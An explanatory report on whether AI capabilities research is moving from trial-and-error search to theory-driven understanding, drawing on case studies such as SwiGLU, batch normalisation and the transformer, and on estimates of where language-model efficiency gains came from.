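# Is AI capabilities research becoming driven by understanding, and would that make it depend more on the best researchers?

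## What the question asks and the background it needs

Capabilities research is the work of making AI systems do more, or do the same with less computing power. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A handful of companies do most of the research. Their researchers have improved these models largely by search, which means trying many changes, with little ability to predict which will help, and keeping those that do. Some people in the field think search is beginning to give way to understanding, where researchers use an explanation of how the system works to identify a good change before anyone has tried it.

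Simon and colleagues make a case of this kind in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They argue that a mathematical theory of how neural networks train is emerging from several bodies of work, and they want this theory to predict experimental results closely from first principles. They expect it to affect practice broadly only once it matures, so their argument is more about where the field is heading than about how this year's models were built.

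A further claim is that if understanding did come to drive progress, progress would depend more on the ability of the best researchers and less on how many researchers and machines a laboratory has.

Either claim could be true without the other. If a theory arrives and its useful content turns out to be a formula for good training settings, any competent engineer could look up the answer, and exceptional researchers might matter less than they do now. If no such theory ever arrives, it could still be true that one would have made the field depend more on the best researchers, though nobody would observe it. Search may also depend on exceptional people, because somebody has to choose which experiments to fund, so evidence that a few researchers matter enormously today would not show that the field understands its systems.

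The answers bear on how fast AI will advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can learn little more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap, according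 to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that the pace determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, which is why safety researchers care about it.

The answers also affect what could slow AI down. A laboratory that finds improvements by running many experiments needs chips, which a government can count. If progress is limited by insight instead, it could jump without a new data centre. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiment than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

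### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's architecture is the arrangement of operations that turns the input into those probabilities. Nearly all leading models use some version of the transformer, a 2017 design whose central operation, attention, lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

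At the start the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. Training repairs this by repeating one step many thousands of times. The training program takes a batch of text, runs the model on it, and computes the loss, a number for how badly the model predicted each token from the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

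where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

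The program then works out the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. It shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. If η is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small, training wastes computing power. (Real systems add refinements. AdamW, a very common one, rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients.)

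Gradients set a model's parameters during training, but people choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training starts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually frank account of how that company built a small open model called SmolLM3, gives a sample list of hyperparameters for a test model. The model has 16 layers and trains for 20,000 steps on batches of about 1.5 million tokens. The learning rate climbs to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps and then declines to a tenth of that. Teams commonly take such values from an earlier model that worked and then test changes to them. The eight published models that Hugging Face compares have peak learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.00042 and use several different schedules for lowering them. A theory that gave the right value beforehand would replace a small part of this trial and error with understanding.

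Compute is the amount of calculation used in a training run or an experiment. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in hours of running time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the calculating.

Training has two broad stages. Pretraining applies the procedure above to a huge and mostly general body of text, which for SmolLM3 came to 11 trillion tokens. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by finetuning it on examples of the behaviour they want and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future.

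People disagree about how much of the progress the loss captures. Pachocki sees pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and post-training as ways to draw them out, which makes pretraining loss the natural thing to track. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), replies that this leaves out at least half the picture. OpenAI's own chart shows similar losses for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. Pachocki concedes part of this, since written-out reasoning drastically raises a model's capabilities without improving its perplexity. Loss can also mislead within pretraining, because a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more capable. Hugging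 Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token in an encyclopedia is easier to guess.

### From an idea to a full training run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's research as a chain of steps. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs, and merge successful improvements into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI gives no worked example, but Hugging Face has published enough about its SmolLM3 model to follow one change through most of these steps.

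The change concerns attention. A transformer runs many attention "heads" side by side, and each one computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has read. While the finished model writes, it keeps all of these in memory. The amount is

$$2 \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head}$$

with the 2 there because the model stores both keys and values. With a separate set for every head, a model of the size of Meta's Llama 3 8B needs about 4 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, and one of the size of Llama 3 70B needs about 20. Grouped-query attention is the idea of letting several heads share one set of keys and values. If 32 heads share 8 sets, the 4 gigabytes become 1. The arithmetic guarantees the saving. It leaves open whether the model gets worse.

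So the team ran an ablation, an experiment that isolates one change to measure its effect. They trained a model of the final size, 3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, less than one percent of the eventual data (Hugging Face, *SmolLM3*, 2025). Grouped-query attention matched the standard version, and the team used it in the full run.

Many tests are smaller still. In Hugging Face's main set-up, a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight GPUs about a day and a half. That is roughly 300 GPU hours, about a thousandth of the 276,480 used for the main run. But finding the recipe still took a lot of compute. The team ran more than a hundred ablations, some of them far larger, and together with debugging they used 161,280 GPU hours, 58% as much as the main run.

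Small tests are useful only if their results carry over to large models, and sometimes they do not. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites his remark as a reason why experiments need so much compute. Hugging Face puts more trust in negative results: if a change hurts a small model, its team rules the change out for a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a reason to doubt even negative results. Multi-query attention, in which all the attention heads share a single set of keys and values, appeared in 2019. It looked unimpressive because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce, but it became important once models grew. A laboratory that discarded everything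 that failed to help at small scale would have rejected it. Josephson suspects that the large companies avoid this mistake by running mid-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, and by employing researchers who have a sense of which unpromising results deserve another look.

Every stage of the research needs engineering work, and much of that work is finding out why something broke. SmolLM3's main training run had to start again after 1 trillion tokens because of a problem that the small tests had not revealed. AI agents now do much of this kind of work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, though very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

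Researchers use judgement mostly before they run anything, when they decide what to test. Ten optional changes to a recipe allow 1,024 combinations, and testing every one at 300 GPU hours each would take more compute than SmolLM3's entire main run. Testing the ten changes individually takes about 3,000 GPU hours, but it misses cases where two changes help only together or cancel out. Hugging Face's team tests one change at a time against the current best recipe and keeps whatever works. The team also warns that a flawless test of an irrelevant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy test of an important one. Someone has to judge which choices are important, because the playbook has no procedure for that.

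Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the inputs combine:

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If labour doubles and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.46. If compute doubles alone, the factor is about 1.37, and if both double, it is 2. Tadepalli describes each input as only as useful as the other allows, but the equation is looser than that. A hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips would still yield nearly 13 times the progress. The equation also has no separate term for the quality of ideas, so a brilliant researcher can be represented only as several ordinary ones. The claim about the best researchers depends on whether several ordinary researchers can in fact replace a brilliant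 one, and whether they still could if research came to rely on understanding instead of search.

### Counting an improvement

Suppose a training recipe reaches a loss of 2.0 after 1,000 GPU hours. A researcher changes the recipe, and it reaches 2.0 after 500. The same loss for half the compute is a twofold gain. Josephson calls the ratio a compute-equivalent gain,

$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

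where *C*(*L*) is the compute that a recipe needs to reach loss *L*. A laboratory can take the gain as a saving, or it can spend the full 1,000 hours and get the model that would previously have cost 2,000. Gains multiply when the changes do not interfere, so a 1.2-fold and a twofold improvement together make 2.4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Josephson quotes, has put the common finds at about 1.2, the occasional ones at about 2 and the rare ones at about 10.

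Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. One small example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that each one-percent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would take nearly three years of full-time labour. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

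The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Epoch AI prefers "software progress", because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs, and may account for much of the several-fold yearly gain that most estimates find. The same change to a training recipe can also bring a larger gain at one scale than at another. And the measure misses some useful work. Josephson puts the training gain from multi-query attention at a factor of about 1, meaning no gain, because it does not bring a model to a given loss any sooner. It saves memory when the finished model runs.

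## What separates search from understanding

It makes sense to treat search and understanding as two ends of a scale, because every laboratory uses both. A researcher who tests a new learning rate already believes that learning rates matter, and researchers still have to test even their confident predictions. An advance is driven by understanding to the extent that researchers had an explanation beforehand, used it to predict the advance, and therefore needed fewer trials to find it.

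Suppose a team lists 1,000 possible changes to its training recipe, and 5 of them would help. If the team can't tell which, it runs about 200 trials for each success. Now suppose that someone has an explanation of training that rules out 950 of the changes, and that all 5 good ones are among the 50 left. The team then needs about 10 trials per success. At 300 GPU hours a trial, roughly what Hugging Face's standard small test costs, the price of an improvement falls from 60,000 GPU hours to 3,000. In general,

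$$\text{trials per success} = \frac{\text{candidates kept}}{\text{good candidates kept}}$$

The number of good changes an explanation keeps matters as much as the number of changes it rules out. If the explanation is partly wrong and keeps only 2 of the 5 good changes, the team needs 25 trials per success, which is still much better than 200, but it never finds the other three. It won't notice the loss, because it doesn't test what it has ruled out. If the explanation has nothing to do with how training works, the 50 remaining changes are a random sample, so the team is back to about 200 trials per success and has probably discarded all the good changes.

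This arithmetic is weak because it depends on which changes researchers list. Experienced researchers leave out thousands of changes they consider hopeless. If they list only 50, and 5 of those are good, they need 10 trials per success without anyone having explained anything. A low number of trials is therefore not enough to show understanding. Researchers also need an explanation that they could write down before the experiments, that another team could apply, and that could turn out to be wrong.

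### What people mistake for understanding

The researchers with the short list have research taste, which is skill at choosing the ideas and experiments that are worth the time and compute. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes his own. He looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. Together, these give him what he calls a top-down belief, which keeps him going when an experiment contradicts him, since the experiment may only have a bug. Taste can save as many trials as an explanation can, but a colleague can't look it up the way they could an explanation, which matters to whether research would depend more on the best researchers.

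A proof developed after a method is found may be correct and deep, but it did not save researchers any trials in finding that method. It counts towards understanding only once someone uses it to choose the next change.

Fitted regularities are harder to classify, because they do allow prediction. Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones without knowing why the curve has that shape. In the discussion of a 2026 post called *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one contributor compares deep learning with astronomers' knowledge of the sun. Deep learning has scaling laws, which resemble the known relations between a star's mass and its brightness, but it has hardly anything like the astronomers' account of how the sun produces its energy. Regularities of this kind make search more efficient, because a laboratory can learn more from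 each small trial, but they don't identify changes that nobody has tried.

Finally, researchers can badly need new ideas without having any explanation that would suggest them. If they try forty strange architectures because the ordinary ones have stopped improving, they are still searching, just across a wider range of designs.

In this report, an explanation that comes from careful experiments counts as understanding even without a theorem, if it tells researchers what to try. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* lists theory, understanding gained through rigorous experiments, and building a working system as separate aims.

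### SwiGLU, batch normalisation and the transformer

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers that process each token separately. In the older version, the layer multiplies the token's numbers *x* by a matrix of parameters, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried gated versions, which compute two lists of numbers from *x* and multiply them entry by entry. The one called SwiGLU is

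$$\text{FFN}_{\text{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

where Swish is a smoother relative of the cut at zero. Shazeer, then at Google, compared five gated layers with three ungated ones. Gated layers have an extra matrix, so he made them narrower to keep the parameters and the calculation equal. After 524,288 training steps all five had a lower loss than any of the ungated three: 1.633 to 1.663, against 1.677 to 1.683. He offered no explanation and credited the results to "divine benevolence".

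SwiGLU's advantage held up in a later retest of many proposed designs. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.806, compared with 1.865 for the plain transformer. Another design, the Evolved Transformer, did worse than the plain version, at 1.890. Most developers of open language models now use SwiGLU or a close relative.

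With no explanation on offer, SwiGLU belongs near the search end of the scale. Still, Shazeer was hardly drawing at random from a list with one good change in 200, because all five of his gated layers worked. Other researchers had introduced gated layers in 2016, and he carried the device over to a new place. That looks like taste, or a good analogy. (Shazeer lists no failed designs beyond the ones in the comparison, so nobody can tell how many trials there really were.)

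An explanation came six years later. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, study a matrix that describes how training on one example changes the model's output on another. Its condition number is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to that ratio. For *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, they find that

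$$\kappa_{\text{ungated}} = O\!\left(\frac{n}{d}\right), \qquad \kappa_{\text{gated}} = O\!\left(\frac{n}{d^2}\right)$$

so gated networks should train faster. The derivation covers two-layer networks with random inputs, in a simplified regime where the parameters barely move from their starting values. That is a long way from a language model, although experiments with the older model GPT-2 also suggest that gating mainly speeds up training. None of this helped Shazeer. It would become useful understanding if someone used the condition number to rank layers that nobody had tested, and the top-ranked ones won in large models.

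Batch normalisation is a more awkward case, because its inventors did have an explanation beforehand. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, started from the fact that each layer learns from the outputs of the layers below, which change at every training step. They called this internal covariate shift and thought that it slowed training. Researchers had long known that a network trains faster when its inputs have an average of zero and a standard spread. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that every layer would benefit from the same treatment, so they rescaled each number *x* inside the network using its mean and variance over the current batch:

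$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \text{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[x]}}$$

Their image classifier matched the accuracy of the original in 14 times fewer training steps.

One part of their reasoning was plainly sound. In early experiments they computed the normalisation outside the training step, and the model blew up. Suppose a layer adds an adjustable constant *b* to its output *u*, and the program then subtracts the average. The constant cancels:

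$$(u + b) - \text{E}[u + b] = u - \text{E}[u]$$

Training keeps changing *b* to lower the loss, but the loss stays the same and *b* grows without limit. Explaining this small problem led Ioffe and Szegedy to the right design, which made normalisation part of the network so that the gradient accounted for it.

Later experiments counted against their larger explanation, that batch normalisation helps by reducing covariate shift. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This made the inputs to each layer shift more than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with batch normalisation and no noise. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalisation from training at all. They also measured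 how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers below it were updated, and by that measure networks with batch normalisation often had more covariate shift than networks without it.

Their own explanation is that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so larger steps are safe. If so, other kinds of normalisation that smooth the loss should work as well, and the ones they tried did, even when those methods increased the shift. The dispute continued. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers an explanation based on separating the length of the weights from their direction. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025), which covers normalisation layers in general, calls it unclear why they help on unseen data and proposes another explanation. Textbooks disagree as well. *Dive into Deep Learning*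 (2021) treats the covariate shift explanation as apparently invalid, while *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it.

Batch normalisation probably belongs near the middle of the scale. Its inventors correctly predicted that it would help, but the older finding about inputs seems to have guided them better than their theory of why. A false explanation can lead researchers to one good change and then mislead them about later ones. Anyone who had used covariate shift to choose the next experiment would have ruled out the noisy version and several of the alternatives, all of which work.

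Researchers understood in advance why the transformer would train faster, but they learned by trial that larger versions would keep improving. Earlier language networks read tokens one after another, which wastes chips built to do many calculations at once, whereas attention can process all the tokens of a training text together. The transformer's inventors at Google therefore had good reason in 2017 to expect faster training, and they got it. Their argument gave no reason to expect that people could enlarge the same design for years and keep getting better models. Sutskever points out that no experiment in the original work used more than 64 GPUs, equal to perhaps two of today's. Patel replies that the field built on the transformer because people kept validating it with more and more compute.

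### The argument over alchemy

Researchers were arguing about how much theory matters before the current methods existed. The statistician Leo Breiman reviewed papers for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, and the growing emphasis on mathematics bothered him. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) used "theory" to mean a mathematical framework with theorems and proofs, and he listed four uses for it. It can provide comfort, by proving that a method which already works does work, or insight into why it works. It can also produce a proven idea that people can apply to data, which he called innovation, or merely suggest something worth trying.

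Comfort and insight come after a method has been tried, so only innovation and suggestion can save trials on that method, although insight may help with the next one. Breiman did not think mathematical theory was critical to machine learning. He wanted explanations and complained that theorems weren't supplying them, and he called for far fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry. One of the open questions he listed was why large neural networks don't overfit, that is, memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

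Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, made the opposite complaint at the same conference in December 2017. While accepting an award for earlier work, he said machine learning had become "alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Hutson's summary in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi argued that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and that they have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another.

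Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that inventions have almost always come before the theory of them. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the telescope preceded optics, because theorists prefer to study simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes useful. He also thinks that demanding theory first does damage. Neural networks came with no guarantee that training would succeed, and by his account the field abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked.

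In the terms used above, the field had filtered its candidates with a bad explanation and thrown out the best one. Learning theory has an example of how that can happen. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how the standard approach since the 1980s had put an upper bound on the gap between training and test error by measuring how complicated a function a model could represent. Taken at face value, those bounds implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters would be useless on new data, but by the mid-2010s networks with tens of millions were more accurate than any other method at recognising images. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, and one of them learned to reproduce 95.2% of those labels. Because the same network, trained the same way, could either memorise random labels or learn real patterns,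 no measure of the network alone could explain why it did one and not the other.

LeCun is persuasive about the danger of requiring a theory too early. But his historical examples don't show that theory stays unhelpful, and they arguably suggest the opposite, since each invention he cites did get its theory. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* adds the case of ships, which people built for millennia before anyone wrote equations for fluid flow. Engines and higher speeds then made the theory more necessary. This pattern suggests that deep learning will eventually be understood, but the gaps range from decades to millennia, so it doesn't tell us when. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) offers a fair defence of theorists in the meantime, arguing that if the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards.

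Institutions also favoured search. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this to the late 1980s, when American funders, disappointed with AI, began to judge it by benchmarks, which are shared datasets on which researchers compete for accuracy. Researchers can use a benchmark to see quickly and clearly whether a trial worked, and an unexplained gain counts for as much as an explained one. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of the field's speed and blame it for discouraging work outside the dominant approach. Because researchers were rewarded for search, its popularity does not show that theory had nothing to offer.

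### What the bitter lesson leaves open

Many people in AI would answer all of this by citing *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

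Michael Nielsen, a scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, disputes some of this in his notes on the essay. The chess machine, Deep Blue, examined up to 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with about 8,000 features, many taken from expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses that a system that learned from the rules alone would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects that Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective gives no guidance on whether to expect the result in five years or a hundred. In factoring large integers, he notes, better algorithms based on human insight have brought more progress than faster chips.

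A larger difficulty with using Sutton here is that the approach that lost in his examples was building knowledge of chess, speech or vision into the system. Understanding-driven capabilities research would need knowledge of how learning systems work, which researchers would use to design better ones. Somebody has to invent the general methods that Sutton recommends, and he doesn't claim that theory is useless for that. One could therefore accept the bitter lesson completely and still expect a theory of training to transform the field. Sutton also mostly uses "search" to mean a program exploring moves or solutions, not researchers trying out changes.

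Many gains come from neither search nor understanding, as Sutton's emphasis on computing power suggests. A laboratory can improve its results by training last year's recipe on twice as many chips. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy says LeCun would have found much that was familiar in 1989 in the architecture and training method of AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. He gives the credit to thousands of engineers who improved chips, hard drives, image collections and software.

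### Sutskever's age of research

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the field was in an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025. He attributed the age of scaling to companies having a recipe that reliably improved with more data and compute, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, so the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that something important will still be missing.

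This is a forecast of search, not a forecast that understanding is about to take over. He describes the earlier research age as people trying one thing after another until something interesting happened, and he expects a return to that. His complaint that there are now more companies than ideas is also about novelty, not explanation.

A wider search would make understanding more valuable without producing any. Suppose researchers run out of the 1,000 changes close to the current recipe and turn to 100,000 stranger ones, of which 20 are good. They would need about 5,000 trials per success. If each trial were large, few laboratories could afford that many, so they would depend more on explanations or somebody's taste to narrow the list.

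One part of the interview does fit an understanding-driven future. Sutskever thinks that models generalise dramatically worse than people, carrying over less of what they learn to new situations, and he suspects that some principle of machine learning explains the human advantage. He says his company's ideas are about understanding generalisation. If he has found such a principle, and it led him to a training method that worked after a handful of trials, that would be a very clear case of progress driven by understanding. He declined to discuss the details, so for now outsiders can rely only on his confidence, which he says comes largely from taste.

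### Three signs of a shift

If understanding were taking over, researchers would more often predict which changes will work. They would have to state each prediction, including the size of the gain, before the training run, and count the ones that failed. One correct prediction would not be enough, because a change can work for a different reason than the one proposed, as batch normalisation seems to have done. An explanation is more credible when several different predictions drawn from it come true, including some that would surprise someone relying on experience, such as that a popular change will stop helping in larger models.

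They would also need fewer trials for each gain. METR's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, about 16 hours of human work for each one-percent speed-up, is a rough starting point. But the number of trials can rise even as understanding grows, because the easy improvements run out first or because AI agents make trials so easy to run that laboratories run more of them. It can also fall without any growth in understanding, because a company hired people with better research taste. The fairest comparison would give two teams the same list of changes to work on and the same compute, but give only one of them the explanation.

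Finally, the largest training runs would use methods that researchers designed from theory. Success in small models is weaker evidence, because many changes that help small models help large ones little or not at all. The strongest candidates so far are rules for carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones. A method can also stay in use after its theory has failed, so it matters whether the theory's other predictions are correct. Outsiders can check for this sign only when a company publishes its training recipe and the reasons for it, which the companies with the largest runs seldom do.

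## Where the gains in language models came from

Much of the improvement in language models since 2012 came from using more compute, which required neither search nor understanding. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimate that over about a decade, training compute grew ten-million-fold, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000, halving it roughly every eight months. That is seven powers of ten from compute and a little over four from methods.

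Ho's team estimated the 22,000 figure by fitting the history of many models at once, so it doesn't show which changes produced the gain. The figure may also be too high. Later models tend to be both larger and better designed, so a statistical fit can easily attribute to design some of the improvement that came from size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a correction by Whitfill (2025) that would reduce the figure about tenfold.

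### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach's team tried to explain the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They started with a small transformer and varied one component at a time, including the activation function, the method of encoding word order, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of two. Common learning-rate schedules hardly differed, and the choice of activation function, of which SwiGLU is a newer example, made only a small difference.

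They also compared the full modern recipe with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads tokens one after another and was the leading design before the transformer. With every tested improvement, the modern recipe needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separately measured gains. The improvements presumably overlap, so a laboratory that multiplies the results of its own ablations is likely to overestimate its progress.

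Some changes were too awkward to test, so the team used other researchers' estimates: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token; threefold for better data; and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, which cut text into tokens. Together with the tested changes, these explain a gain of about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Improvements that grow with compute

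The ablations used small models, and the missing factor may come from changes that help large models more. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team then removed four refinements added to the transformer since 2017, and the resulting model lagged the modern one by about the same factor at every size. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with the compute used, while the later refinements mostly aren't.

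A change like this can look like steady yearly progress long after anyone has had a new idea. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for an old design and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for a new one. Setting the two equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_{\text{new}}^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

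If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.08, the gain grows with the cube root of compute. A hypothetical laboratory switches to the new design when the gain is 30, and after that its only change is to quadruple its compute every year.

| Years since the switch | Compute the laboratory uses | Compute the old design would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
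| 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 190 | 48 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,210 | 76 |
| 3 | 64 | 7,680 | 120 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 310,000 | 302 |

Someone who compares each year's model with the old design would report algorithmic progress of 59% a year, even though nobody has improved the method. They would report no progress if they compared it with the recipe from year 0. Gundlach and colleagues work through a more realistic case, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% against ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

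They identify one other scale-dependent change, which corrected a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, fitted a scaling law and advised developers to put extra compute mainly into larger models and less into more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's test models, parameters his team left uncounted, and a fixed-length warm-up period. The two recommendations nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan tested and diverge at larger sizes.

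When the gains are extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything that doesn't depend on scale for 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide up the 3,360 is on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it and the transformer alone for 72%.

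These estimates extrapolate a long way from very small models. They are sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with compute, although the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, but for many models outsiders don't know whether they had.

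If the estimate is roughly right, the balance between search and understanding up to 2023 depends heavily on the transformer. Its inventors predicted faster training, but that doesn't explain the advantage measured here, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, and parallel calculation saves time without reducing the number of operations. People discovered the measured advantage largely by building bigger models. Chinchilla was also closer to search than to understanding, since Hoffmann's team replaced one fitted formula with a better one after many expensive training runs. With an explanation of why parameters and data should grow together, researchers might have found the mistake in the earlier formula sooner.

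Small trials are also worst at finding changes whose benefits depend on scale, such as multi-query attention. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better. An explanation that predicted which changes help more as compute grows could therefore be far more useful than one that led to another 1.2-fold improvement.

### Five kinds of work

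Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, draws on these results for a broader breakdown of the gains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from methods for handling long texts, optimisation for particular hardware, better data, and new kinds of training and use.

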